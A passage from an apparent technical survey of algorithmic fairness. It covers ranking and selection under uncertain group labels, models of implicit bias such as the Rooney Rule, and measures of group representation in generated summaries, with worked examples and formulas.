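$$\max_\ell \sqrt{\frac{1}{2U_{k\ell}}\log\frac{1}{4\delta}}.$$

In the proof, every item has the same probability of belonging to a given group, so reordering the items changes nothing. For example, with four groups and equal representation, each group may have at most 25 of the first 100 places. If $\delta$ is 1%, the formula gives an excess of 25% over that limit, so no algorithm can guarantee with 99% certainty that a group will get at most 31 places. For equal representation, the proof covers four or more groups, but the coin-toss figures show the same effect with two.

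The pattern is right, but the constants make the upper guarantee useless for lists of ordinary length. For 25 positions, two groups and $\delta = 0.1$, $\gamma_{25}$ is about 23, which puts the upper limit for a group above 300 when there are only 25 places. A sharper version of the theorem, for bounds that grow in proportion to $k$, reduces $\gamma_{25}$ to 0.74, but the upper limit is still at least 21 of the 25 places. In their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi use a slack parameter of only 0.014 at this position, which works well but is not supported by a proof.

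Even checking whether any ranking meets the relaxed constraint is NP-hard. The practical algorithm therefore solves a linear program that allows fractional assignments, then converts the solution into an actual ranking. It does this by merging the rankings that make up the fractional solution step by step, which keeps each group's count close to its fractional value. Drawing one of those rankings instead could violate the bounds. Merging adds a constant factor to the permitted excess and loses a little utility.

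### Gains in fairness

Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested the method by selecting and ranking 25 of 500 items under equal-representation bounds of varying strictness. They used three kinds of data:

- synthetic scores and probabilities, where 40% of the items labeled as the minority group and 10% of those labeled as the majority really belonged to the other group
- Google image results for occupations, with the aim of balancing pictures that fit an occupation's gender stereotype against those that don't
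- the chess players from the study by Ghosh and colleagues, in four groups by race and gender

The fairness score depends on the gaps between the groups' counts in the top 5, the top 10 and so on. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fairest. The table compares the new method with existing algorithms that used each item's most likely label, and with an earlier method that uses probabilities to choose a balanced set and then sorts the items by their scores.

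| Data | Expected counts | Guessed labels | Balanced set, then sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.81 | at most 0.68 (strict bounds) | 0.79 |
| Images | 0.81 | at most 0.77 | at most 0.70 |
| Chess players | 0.67 | 0.61 | at most 0.53 |

The new method's highest fairness score was 2 to 10% above that of the best alternative. On the synthetic data, it kept at least 98% of the maximum utility. Ranking that data purely by score gave a fairness score of 0.75. The algorithms with guessed labels produced less fair lists than this when the bounds limited each group to 60% of the places or less. The bounds needed to satisfy the 80% rule fall within that range.

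However, the same bounds gave scores above 0.99 with correct labels, so the method recovers only part of the score lost when labels are missing. Scores improve with longer lists, as the theory predicts. On the synthetic data, the best score rose from 0.76 with 10 places to 0.85 with 30.

In another test on the images, the researchers flipped labels at random to vary the error rate. The new method was over 6.8% fairer than any alternative when at least 10% of the labels were flipped, but 3.3% less fair than the ordinary algorithms when all labels were correct. This suggests that a system with reliable labels should use the ordinary algorithms.

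### Wrong probabilities and shared errors

The proofs assume that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 70% of the items given a 70% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it. The probabilities in two of the experiments were not calibrated. More than 75% of the images given a 25 to 50% probability of showing a man did show one. Only 31% of the chess players given a probability above 75% of being a nonwhite man had that label in the data. The method still gave the fairest rankings in both experiments, but this shows only that it tolerated these particular errors.

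Calibration errors are more dangerous than random ones because they don't average out. If 100 people each have a stated probability of 50% of belonging to a group but a true probability of 30%, the expected count is wrong by 20, and with 1,000 people it is wrong by 200. The slack, measured in people, grows only with the square root of the list's length, so the error will exceed it on a long enough list.

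Correlated errors also undermine the guarantee. Suppose 100 pictures come from the same photo album and all show people of one group, but the classifier can't distinguish which of two groups it is. Each picture's probability of belonging to each group is correctly set at 50%. The expected count of 50 per group satisfies equal representation, but the actual count for each group is either 0 or 100. Mehrotra and Vishnoi recommend checking the assumptions on data from the application and note that strategic misreporting requires a different model.

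A classifier can also be well calibrated on a whole collection but wrong about the results of a particular search. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, study this when estimating a group's share of a ranking. Suppose a classifier recognizes 80% of the articles about women and wrongly includes 10% of the others. If a tenth of the articles in a ranking are about women, it will report 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17%. One can correct this by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

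$$\frac{0.17-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.10.$$

A classifier's error rates may be different for the articles that a query retrieves, so Jaenich and colleagues run the same query on a separate collection with known labels and estimate the classifier's errors from those results. They tested several versions on 97 queries over Wikipedia articles, using 10,000 labeled articles for the correction. The best version estimated fairness more accurately than counting predicted labels, but the improvement was statistically significant only when attributes had several values, not when the researchers reduced them to two groups. The correction estimates the groups' shares without identifying each item's group, so it can detect an unfair ranking but can't determine which items to move.

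Ghosh and colleagues also object that rankings based on probabilities, like those with equal exposure, are fair only on average. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's guarantee applies to each individual ranking, but for short lists it is too loose to answer this objection. As an alternative, Ghosh and colleagues discuss collecting the labels openly and carefully. They say that if people are reluctant to give their labels, designers should reconsider whether an algorithm should rank people at all.

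### Dialect in summaries of tweets

For some groups, even good probabilities are hard to get. Dialects on social media, for example, have no sharp boundaries and change so quickly that a classifier soon becomes outdated. In *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, Keswani and Celis (2020) measured how well standard extractive summarizers represent dialects, then developed a correction that needs no dialect labels for the posts in the collection.

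They tested seven summarizers. TF-IDF and Hybrid TF-IDF score a post by how often its words occur, while LexRank and TextRank score it by its similarity to other posts. Centroid-Word2Vec favors posts close to the average of the collection, MMR penalizes repetition, and SummaRuNNer is a neural network trained on news articles.

The main dataset, TwitterAAE, has about 60 million posts from 2013, each with estimated probabilities that its writer belonged to different demographic groups. Keswani and Celis kept only posts that a model classified as African-American English (AAE) or white English with at least 99% probability. This left about 102,000 AAE posts and 1.06 million white English posts. They drew collections of 5,000 posts, of which 8.7% to 90% were in AAE, and repeated each test 50 times. Summaries of 50 posts generally had a smaller share of AAE than the collection, even when most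 of the collection was in AAE. Hybrid TF-IDF did better in longer summaries.

For each of 35 keywords, they also summarized all the posts containing it. AAE made up 10% of the posts with "funny" but only 2 to 6% of the summaries. Some keywords were exceptions. AAE made up 20% of the posts with "morning", and two summarizers at least doubled that share. Avoiding repetition did not reliably help, since Centroid-Word2Vec also discards near-duplicates and still underrepresented AAE.

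Keswani and Celis suspect that the scoring formulas respond to structural differences between the dialects, but they did not test this. AAE posts average about 8 words and white English posts about 11. The white English posts also have a vocabulary more than four times as large, partly because there are ten times as many of them.

### Selecting with a control set

Their correction uses a *control set*, a small collection of example posts with equal numbers from each dialect. It takes an existing summarizer as a black box and needs only the importance score $A(x)$ that the summarizer gives each post $x$. For each example $z$ in the control set, the post's combined score is

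$$DS(x,z) = (1-\alpha)\,A(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(z,x),$$

where sim measures the similarity of the two posts' words and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of similarity. Each example in turn contributes its highest-scoring post that is not already in the summary, and the rounds continue until the summary is full.

Suppose the control set has one AAE example and one white English example, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the summary has room for two posts. Posts X and Z are in white English and post Y is in AAE.

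| Post | Importance | Similarity to AAE example | Similarity to white English example | Combined score, AAE | Combined score, white English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Selecting by importance alone would put X and Z in the summary. With the control set, the AAE example contributes Y and the white English example contributes X. But if Y's importance were 0.1, its combined score for the AAE example would fall to 0.50. The AAE example would then contribute X, the white English example would contribute Z, and the summary would contain no AAE. The method improves diversity in many cases, but it does not guarantee any group a particular share.

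Choosing the control set still takes some labels. For TwitterAAE, Keswani and Celis used 500 labeled posts to find the balanced set of 28 that best predicted the dialect of other posts. They predicted each post's dialect from the most similar example in the set. Because the set is small, speakers of a dialect can review it and suggest changes.

On collections with 50% AAE posts, Centroid-Word2Vec produced summaries with about 40% AAE posts when it used the control set, significantly more than without it. The control set raised the AAE share in LexRank's summary for the keyword "twitter" from 4% to 22%, twice the 11% in the collection. It lowered the share in TextRank's summary for "funny" from 6% to 4%.

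Keswani and Celis also tested the method on 3,943 of the Claritin tweets, 38% of them by men. The control set had 20 posts, half by men and half by women, and each summary had 100 posts. The table gives the share of posts by men and the ROUGE-1 F1 score against three human-written summaries.

| Summarizer | Men, standard | Men, control set | ROUGE, standard | ROUGE, control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
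| TF-IDF | 31% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hybrid TF-IDF | 62% | 54% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| LexRank | 41% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| TextRank | 62% | 52% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| SummaRuNNer | 35% | 43% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Centroid-Word2Vec | 41% | 44% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

All six summaries moved closer to an equal split, and five of them also became more similar to the human summaries. FairSumm, which uses the gender labels, reached exactly 50% men and a ROUGE score of 0.53. However, a 50% target favors the control set, which is evenly split. Measured against the collection's 38%, the summaries from three of the six methods (LexRank, SummaRuNNer and Centroid-Word2Vec) became less representative.

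On a third dataset of general Twitter posts, using the control set made two of the six summaries less balanced by gender. The researchers suggest a larger $\alpha$ or a different control set in such cases. But a user needs at least some labeled posts to discover that a summary has become less balanced.

### Adding noise to a ranking

A ranking can also become fairer without any information about the group in question. Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute*, start from an existing ranking $\pi_0$ and randomly change its order. They draw a new ranking $\pi$ from the *Mallows distribution*,

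$$\Pr[\pi] \propto e^{-\theta\, d(\pi,\pi_0)},$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. A large $\theta$ keeps the new ranking close to the original, and $\theta = 0$ gives a completely random shuffle. The system can draw several rankings and keep the best one by a chosen measure, such as utility.

For the three candidates in the first section, sorting by score puts the two men, A and B, ahead of the woman, C. With $\theta = 0.5$, a single draw has a 49% chance of putting C in the top two, even though the method never uses gender. The average DCG falls from 5.21 to 4.99, or about 4%. A constraint that uses her label puts her in the top two every time and lowers DCG by only a quarter of one percent.

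Noise helps because it moves a ranking toward a random shuffle, in which every group has its proportional share on average. This applies to every group, including those nobody recorded. But noise can't produce equal representation when the groups differ in size, and a small group can still get less than its share in any single draw. In simulations by Kliachkin and colleagues with ten people split into two equal groups, noise greatly reduced the number of violated prefix bounds when the original ranking was very unfair, but slightly increased it when the original was already fair.

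Kliachkin and colleagues then tested the method on 1,000 people in a German credit dataset, ranked by the amount of credit. The starting rankings were fair overall to four groups defined by age and sex, and housing (owned, rented or free) was treated as the unknown attribute. They compared the results with DetConstSort and two other algorithms that use age and sex, and report that added noise can give a more balanced result across attributes, including housing. Adding noise lowered utility, but the gap narrowed as the lists grew from 10 to 100 places, and the best of 15 draws came close to the utility of the exact optimum under the age and sex constraints. They tested only one real dataset and leave formal fairness guarantees to future work.

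## When the scores themselves are biased

If utility means the total of a system's own scores, a group constraint can't raise it, because a constraint only rules out some of the possible rankings. But scores are estimates, and a recruiter cares about how good the candidates really are. If the scores are systematically too low for one group, a constraint can move better candidates up the list.

### The Rooney Rule

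In 2002 the National Football League, criticized for having so few African American head coaches, began requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for every head coaching job. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies later adopted versions of this *Rooney Rule*. Supporters argue that bias keeps good candidates off shortlists. Critics reply that a shortlist without minority candidates may contain the strongest applicants.

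Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, turned this dispute into a mathematical question. Each candidate $i$ has a *latent utility* $w_i$, the value they would really bring, and an *observed utility* $\hat w_i$, the committee's estimate of it. For group $a$ the estimate is correct. For group $b$ it is too low by a constant factor:

$$\hat w_i = \beta\, w_i, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

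With β = 1/2, a candidate from group $b$ with a true score of 0.8 appears to score 0.4. (Kleinberg and Raghavan divide by a number above 1, but later papers multiply by β.) The committee doesn't correct the error, because it is unaware of its bias or unwilling to adjust for it. Under this model, a man and a woman with the same observed score are not equally good, which weakens the objection that group bounds treat equal candidates unequally.

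Whether the Rooney Rule helps depends on how far the best candidates are ahead of the rest. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the share of candidates with a true score of at least $t$ is $t^{-(1+\delta)}$, a *power law* that roughly fits citations and sales in creative professions. A small $\delta$ means a few candidates score far above everyone else.

The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. It has two finalists to choose, and the rule makes it replace the second-best majority candidate with the best minority candidate. If the best majority candidate is worth $z$ on average, the second-best is worth $\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}z$. The best minority candidate is worth $r^{1/(1+\delta)}z$, where $r$ is the number of minority candidates per majority candidate. The rule therefore raises the expected quality of the shortlist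 if

$$r > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}.$$

For δ = 1, this requires more than 25 minority candidates for every 100 majority candidates. For δ = 0.1, 8 for every 100 are enough.

With milder bias, the rule can lower quality. If the groups are equally large and δ = 1, Kleinberg and Raghavan's general formula implies that the rule helps only if β is below about 0.54. Even an unbiased committee would pick both finalists from the majority a quarter of the time, and the rule would then replace a stronger candidate with a weaker one. But if scores have a maximum, such as 1, the rule improves quality on average in a large pool with equal groups. Two majority candidates will almost always be close enough to the maximum to outrank every marked-down candidate, so the rule replaces the second-best of one group with the best of an equally good group.

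### Bounds that recover the best ranking

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extended the model to rankings with a lower bound on every prefix. Suppose three men and three women compete for four ranked places, and β is 1/2 for the women. The table shows the true DCG of three rankings in two cases.

| | Best candidate is a man | Best candidate is a woman |
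|---|---|---|
| Men's true scores | 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 |
| Women's true scores | 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 |
| Sorted by observed score | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| At least $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$ women in the top k | 2.14 | 2.10 |
| Best possible | 2.14 | 2.14 |

In the first case, the observed scores rank three men above a woman who is better than two of them. The proportional bounds restore the correct order and recover the whole loss. In the second case, the bounds recover about four fifths of the loss because they still allow a man to take first place.

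In their first theorem, Celis and colleagues show that for any set of true scores, some lower bounds recover the full utility, whatever the value of β. These bounds are the number of people from each group in each prefix of the true best ranking. In the second case, they would require a woman in first place and two women in the top three. They work because multiplying all the women's scores by the same number doesn't change the order among the women, so once each place goes to the right group, it also goes to the right person.

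However, finding these bounds requires knowing the true scores. No fixed rule is optimal in both cases above, because the top position should go to a man in the first and a woman in the second. The observed scores favor a man in both, so any rule that permits a man at the top produces the wrong ranking in the second case.

The second theorem doesn't need individual scores. It assumes that both groups' true scores come from the same continuous distribution, which can have any shape. A person's group is then unrelated to their rank, so the true ranking mixes the groups at random, like the shuffle in hyperFA\*IR, and each group has its proportional share of the top $k$ on average. If 30 of 100 applicants are women, the average positions of the first three women are 3.3, 6.5 and 9.8.

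The third theorem is that if the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, proportional bounds recover nearly all the utility without anyone knowing β. The relative shortfall disappears as the list grows, at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a DCG list of $n$ places. For example, suppose a firm chooses 50 people from 100 men and 100 women, and their order doesn't matter. With β = 1/2, no woman appears to score above 0.5, so the firm picks roughly the top 50 men, whose true scores average 0.75. With proportional bounds it picks the top 25 of each group, who average about 0.875, which is almost the best possible. The true top 50 might contain 22 or 28 women instead of 25, but the bounds would then swap only people close to the cutoff, which barely lowers the average.

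The gain depends heavily on the size of the bias. With β = 0.9, this firm loses only 0.4% of the utility by ignoring the bias, so the bounds can recover little.

### Engineering entrance scores

Celis and colleagues tested the bounds on the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), using the scores of 384,977 candidates, about a quarter of them women. Men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2.

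In one set of simulations, they treated the exam scores as true and imagined a later employer who undervalues women. They drew 1,000 candidates at a time from distributions fitted to the scores, multiplied the women's scores by 1/4, 1/2 or 1, and ranked the top 100 with the greedy algorithm. When the women's scores were biased, lower bounds up to the women's proportional share raised the true utility, and the best bound brought it close to the maximum. Without bias, the bounds lowered utility only slightly unless they were very strict. The results were similar for researchers' citation counts, which have far more extreme values.

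In another simulation, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam itself underestimates women. They cite research finding that standardized tests understate the ability of negatively stereotyped students, and they point to girls' poorer access to schooling in India. They set a woman's true score at

$$s' = 1.076\,(s+105) - 105,$$

where $s$ is her exam score and −105 is the lowest possible mark. They chose 1.076 because it makes the women's average equal to the men's. With 10,000 places, selecting by exam score alone admits about 10% women. Requiring any share of women from 11% to 19.4% raised the average true score of those admitted, and the best share was 15%.

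That is well below the women's proportional share of about 25%, and selecting that share would have lowered the average. This is probably because the correction equalizes the averages but not the spreads. The men's standard deviation is 52 points and the women's is about 42 after the correction, so proportionally fewer women are among the top few percent. Proportional bounds are therefore a poor default in a very selective process unless the groups' distributions match at the top, not just on average.

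The range from 11% to 19.4% also results from the assumed correction and is not evidence that the exam is biased. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that if the scores are accurate, any scheme that admits more women must lower the average.

### If the groups really differ

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the groups' true scores have the same distribution, because real differences seem small in many settings compared with the effects of bias, and because identical distributions are the natural first case to study. But we can't confirm this assumption from the observed scores.

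Suppose the 100 men's observed scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the 100 women's are uniform between 0 and 0.8. This could be because the groups are equally good and β is 0.8, or because the scores are correct and the women's are lower. Choosing the 50 highest scores selects about 33 men and 17 women. Switching to 25 of each raises the true utility by 1.6% if the scores are biased, and lowers it by 1.6% if they are correct. The observed scores are the same in both cases, so justifying the constraint requires other evidence, such as how people perform after they are hired.

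### If the order within a group is wrong

The recovery theorems also assume that the scores rank the members of each group correctly. Random errors break this assumption, but constraints can still help. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies scores that are right on average but noisier for one group, for example because recruiters have less experience judging its members. When fewer than half of the candidates are selected, picking the highest scores favors the group with noisier scores, because more of its members get very high scores by luck.

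Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of true quality, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for the first group, but the second group's scores contain noise as large as the real variation. Taking the top 10% of scores overall selects about 6% of the first group and 14% of the second, and the average true quality of those selected is 1.39. Taking the top 10% of each group instead raises that average to 1.50.

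Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always raise quality in this model if true quality is normally distributed and the selector ignores groups. Equal rates may not help a selector who accounts for the noise. In the example, such a selector would take about 14% of the group with exact scores and 6% of the other, for an average quality of 1.53, and equal rates would lower this. Equal rates can also reduce quality when selection is only a first round and true quality emerges later, though the possible loss is much smaller than the gains in other cases.

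The order within a group can also be wrong because its members face different amounts of bias. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, mention a Swedish study of fellowship applications in which women without ties to the committee scored lower than women with ties and men without ties. Their main model multiplies a candidate's true score by a bias factor β for each disadvantaged group the candidate belongs to. If β is 1/2 for women and 1/2 for Black candidates, the observed scores of Black women are a quarter of their true scores. White women will then fill most of the places reserved for women, and Black men most of those reserved for Black candidates.

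When scores are uniformly distributed, even the best bounds on the separate groups can leave the true utility as low as 8/9 of the maximum. Mehrotra and colleagues show that nearly proportional bounds on each combination of groups, such as Black women and white women, recover almost all of the maximum utility without knowing the multipliers. But many public statistics report only one attribute at a time, which is a drawback for this approach.

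### From the shortlist to the job

US law prohibits hiring quotas, so most diversity rules apply to the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that a balanced shortlist may change little about who gets the job. If most applicants are men, the software must go further down its list of women than its list of men to balance the shortlist. If the manager judges candidates exactly as the software does, the manager will find the shortlisted women weaker and hire the same people as without the rule. If the manager's judgments are unrelated to the software's, half of those hired will be women.

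The researchers used nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms to simulate balanced shortlists. The effect on hiring varied by type of job and was sometimes negligible. It depended mainly on how closely the software's scores matched the managers' preferences. The researchers propose shortlisting candidates whom the manager is likely to overlook but who are competitive by the manager's criteria. In the simulations, this approach increased the share of women hired without much loss of quality.

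Parasurama and Ipeirotis's theory assumes that neither set of scores is biased, so these results don't contradict the case for the Rooney Rule. If the software underestimates women and the manager sees their true quality at the interview, the women on the shortlist will do better than their scores predict. But if the manager shares the software's bias, a constraint on the shortlist can't correct the final decision.

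### Admission to several colleges

Many admission systems fill places at several colleges at once. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which all the colleges use the same score. The standard method takes candidates in order of score, highest first, and gives each a place at their favorite college that still has room.

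Suppose two groups are equally large, their true scores are uniform, and there are places for half of all candidates. If the scores of one group are multiplied by β, its members are only β times as likely to get a place. They are also at most β times as likely to get their first choice. In a large pool, the utility falls to a fraction

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{4\beta}{3(1+\beta)^2}$$

of the maximum. With β = 1/2, members of the underrated group have half the chance of a place, but the utility falls by less than 4%. A system can therefore be very unfair to a group at little cost to the colleges, so they have little incentive to notice.

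An overall quota gives each group its share of places, but the underrated candidates still choose last and get the least popular colleges. Celis and colleagues (2024) instead divide the places at every college in proportion to the groups' sizes and run a separate allocation for each group. If both groups have the same distributions of true scores and preferences, this method brings utility, overall representation and access to first choices close to their best values, and it doesn't require knowing β.

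They tested this with the 2009 exam scores and the 33 most sought-after IIT programs, simulating applicants' preferences because the real ones were not available. With quotas at each program, applicants in the worse-off group were at least 90% as likely to get their first choice as those in the other group. With an overall quota, they were at most 50% as likely. This is partly because dividing each program's places proportionally almost guarantees similar access when both groups want the same programs. In a test on synthetic data where the groups' preferences differed, the figure for program quotas could fall to 75%, but it was still higher than with an overall quota.

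### Effort before the exam

All these models take candidates' true scores as fixed, but scores also depend on how hard people choose to prepare. In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) model an exam that measures everyone accurately, but which one group expects to gain less from passing. For example, women may expect lower pay than men with the same degree. If passing is worth $v$ to a member of the group that expects more, it is worth $\rho v$ to the corresponding member of the other group, with $\rho < 1$.

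In a large contest, the candidates settle on a common standard $t$. Anyone who values success at more than $t$ makes just enough effort to reach the standard, and everyone else makes none. Suppose the groups are equally large, a tenth of all candidates can pass, and valuations are uniform between 0 and 1 in the first group and between 0 and ρ in the second. If ρ = 0.85, the standard is 0.83, and about 17% of the first group pass but only 3% of the second, a ratio of 0.16. Satisfying the 80% rule would require ρ to be at least 0.976. In a very selective contest, a small difference in expected rewards produces a large difference in results, even though the exam is unbiased.

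Celis and colleagues applied this model to the 2024 round of the IIT entrance exam, in which 28.9% of the men and 19.4% of the women qualified. The model reproduces this gap if women value success 88% as much as men do. The 88% is the value the model needs to explain the whole gap, not a measurement of women's expectations. Biased scoring or unequal schooling could produce the same pass rates. Celis and colleagues say estimating ρ from real data remains an open problem.

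In this model, a constraint also changes the scores. If the top tenth of each group passes, the second group's standard falls from 0.83 to 0.77 and the first group's rises to 0.90. The lower standard makes the effort worthwhile for more of the second group's members, and their average effort more than triples. The average score of those who pass rises slightly, from 0.827 to 0.833.

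## Threshold measures of representation in generated text

Quotas require a system that chooses among existing items. An abstractive summary contains no such items, so researchers instead check how well groups are represented in the finished text. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate each group's share of a summary and call the summary unfair if any group's share is too far below its share of the source.

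Zhang and colleagues applied their measures to six collections: the Claritin and election tweets that Dash and colleagues used, Yelp and Amazon reviews, US Supreme Court arguments, and public debates. Depending on the collection, the groups are genders, political leanings, sentiments, star ratings or individual speakers. The target can be proportional representation, equal representation or any other shares the user prefers. They use proportional representation because a summary is meant to shorten a text without changing its balance.

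### Estimating a group's share of a summary

Every post has a group label, so the source shares can be computed by counting words. Counting words instead of posts gives more weight to groups that write longer posts. For example, if a source had equal numbers of posts in African-American English and white English, with the average lengths that Keswani and Celis found, African-American English would make up 42% of the words.

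The summary has no labels, so Zhang and colleagues use three methods to attribute it to groups. The simplest, N-gramScore, looks up each word of the summary in each group's posts. A word that only one group used counts toward that group, and a word that several groups used counts toward all of them. Suppose a summary has 20 words, of which 12 appear in both women's and men's tweets, 6 only in women's and 2 only in men's. The counts are 18 for women and 14 for men, so women's share is 56%. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n words, but the researchers match only single words. When they tried sequences of two or three, more than 80% of the summaries had no match.

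Word matching can't tell that "drowsy" in a summary may come from "sleepy" in a tweet. BERTScore handles this by comparing words through the vectors that a neural network, BERT, assigns to them in context. BARTScore uses another network, BART, to estimate how probable the summary is as a text generated from one group's posts. Both methods give one score $z_k$ per group, which the researchers turn into shares with the *softmax* function:

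$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l/T}}.$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the shares. If BARTScore gives −3.00 for women's tweets and −3.05 for men's, women's share is 51% at $T=1$, 62% at $T=0.1$ and 99% at $T=0.01$. Zhang and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1 because the results then agreed best with human annotations.

All three methods bias the groups' measured shares toward equality. If a summary uses only words that both groups used, or fits both groups' posts equally well, each group gets 50%, whatever its share of the source. If women wrote 80% of the source, such a summary gives them a representation ratio of 0.63. With a threshold of 0.8, it counts as unfair to women, even if they made every point in it. The same happens whenever one of two groups wrote more than 62.5% of the source. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found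 more unfair summaries of Claritin tweets when the source was not split evenly between men and women.

### Agreement with human judgment

To validate the shares, four annotators divided summaries into single facts and marked which group's posts supported each one. In a pilot round, their agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The shares from BARTScore correlated with the annotators' shares at about 0.91.

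This high correlation comes from a narrow test, which covers only BARTScore and summaries of Claritin tweets by one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The annotators labeled 20 examples from this collection, and the researchers used the same comparison to choose the temperature. The Claritin collection also has only two groups, so the result may not extend to a debate with ten speakers.

A second test used artificial summaries of 100 sets of Claritin tweets. Some summaries contained five tweets by men, and others contained five tweets with the same gender mix as the source. All three methods rated the all-male summaries as much less fair. N-gramScore showed the smallest difference, because many of the words in men's tweets also occur in women's.

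For real summaries, the measured rate of unfairness depends heavily on the choice of method. With a threshold of 0.8, 22% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Yelp summaries were unfair when measured with N-gramScore, 34% with BERTScore and 60% with BARTScore. Zhang and colleagues report the average of the three as their main result, but averaging doesn't determine which method is right.

Human judgment does not settle the matter either. The annotators both counted facts and rated how well each summary represented each group overall. For Claritin, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least fair of four models by fact counts, with 82% of its summaries unfair, but the fairest by overall ratings, with 45% unfair. The samples were small, but a reversal this large suggests that people's judgments of fairness depend on how researchers ask the question.

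### The four measures

Let $p_k$ be group $k$'s share of the source, $q_k$ its share of the summary, and $r$ the number of groups. The **Binary Unfair Rate** (BUR) starts from a yes-or-no verdict on each summary:

$$\mathrm{BUR}(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_k < \tau\, p_k \text{ for at least one group } k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Averaging the verdicts over a collection gives the fraction of summaries that are unfair. Since this doesn't distinguish a near miss from a summary that leaves a group out, Zhang and colleagues add the **Unfair Error Rate** (UER), which averages the groups' shortfalls $s_k$:

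$$\mathrm{UER} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} s_k, \qquad s_k = \max(0,\; p_k - q_k).$$

The **area under the curve** (AUC) avoids the choice of a single threshold by averaging BUR over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{BUR}(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

The last measure, **Second-Order Fairness** (SOF), is meant to show whether some groups fare worse than others. It is the average distance of the shortfalls from their mean, which is the UER:

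$$\mathrm{SOF} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \left| s_k - \mathrm{UER} \right|.$$

Lower values are better for all four. Suppose a model summarizes restaurant reviews with the following shares.

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of summary | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Representation ratio | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Shortfall (percentage points) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

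With τ = 0.8, BUR is 1, because the neutral reviews have a ratio of 0.75. UER is (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.3 percentage points. AUC is 0.25, because the summary passes every threshold up to 0.75 and fails every higher one. The shortfalls differ from their mean by 3.3, 1.7 and 1.7 points, so SOF is 2.2 points.

### Simpler forms of AUC and UER

The 0.25 in this example is 1 minus the lowest representation ratio, and the same holds for any summary if the source shares and the summary shares each sum to one. A summary fails exactly those thresholds that are above its lowest ratio. The lowest ratio can't exceed 1, because the summary shares would then add up to more than the source shares. Therefore

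$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \min_k \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

Zhang and colleagues approximate the integral with ten thresholds, but this formula gives it exactly. By the same formula, an average AUC of 0.25 means that the worst-represented group in each summary gets, on average, 75% of its proportional share.

UER has a simpler form too. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. When both sets of shares sum to one, the shortfalls of some groups add up to exactly the surpluses of the others, so the total shortfall is half of that sum. UER divides the total shortfall by the number of groups:

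$$\mathrm{UER} = \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{r} |p_k - q_k|.$$

The total variation distance in the restaurant example is 10%, so a tenth of the summary would have to move from one group to another to match the source. UER divides by the number of groups, which makes this harder to see and limits UER to at most 50% with two groups and 20% with five. A low value may therefore simply reflect a large number of groups.

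This affects comparisons between collections. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average UER of 9.2% for Claritin, which has two groups, and 5.8% for Amazon reviews, which have five groups, one for each star rating. Multiplying by the number of groups gives distances of 18% for Claritin and 29% for Amazon, so the Amazon summaries have the larger distance even though their lower UER makes them look fairer. Comparing models on the same collection is safer because the divisor doesn't change if the groups are the same.

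AUC and UER can also rank two summaries of the same source in opposite orders. Suppose three groups account for 50%, 45% and 5% of the source.

| Summary shares | BUR (τ = 0.8) | AUC | UER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5%, 47.5%, 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.7% |
| 60%, 36%, 4% | 0 | 0.2 | 3.3% |

The first summary leaves out the smallest group, yet its UER is half that of the second. Omitting a small group creates a shortfall of only a few percentage points, so it barely raises UER. AUC is a better measure for a user who mainly wants to avoid leaving out small groups.

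### A threshold of zero

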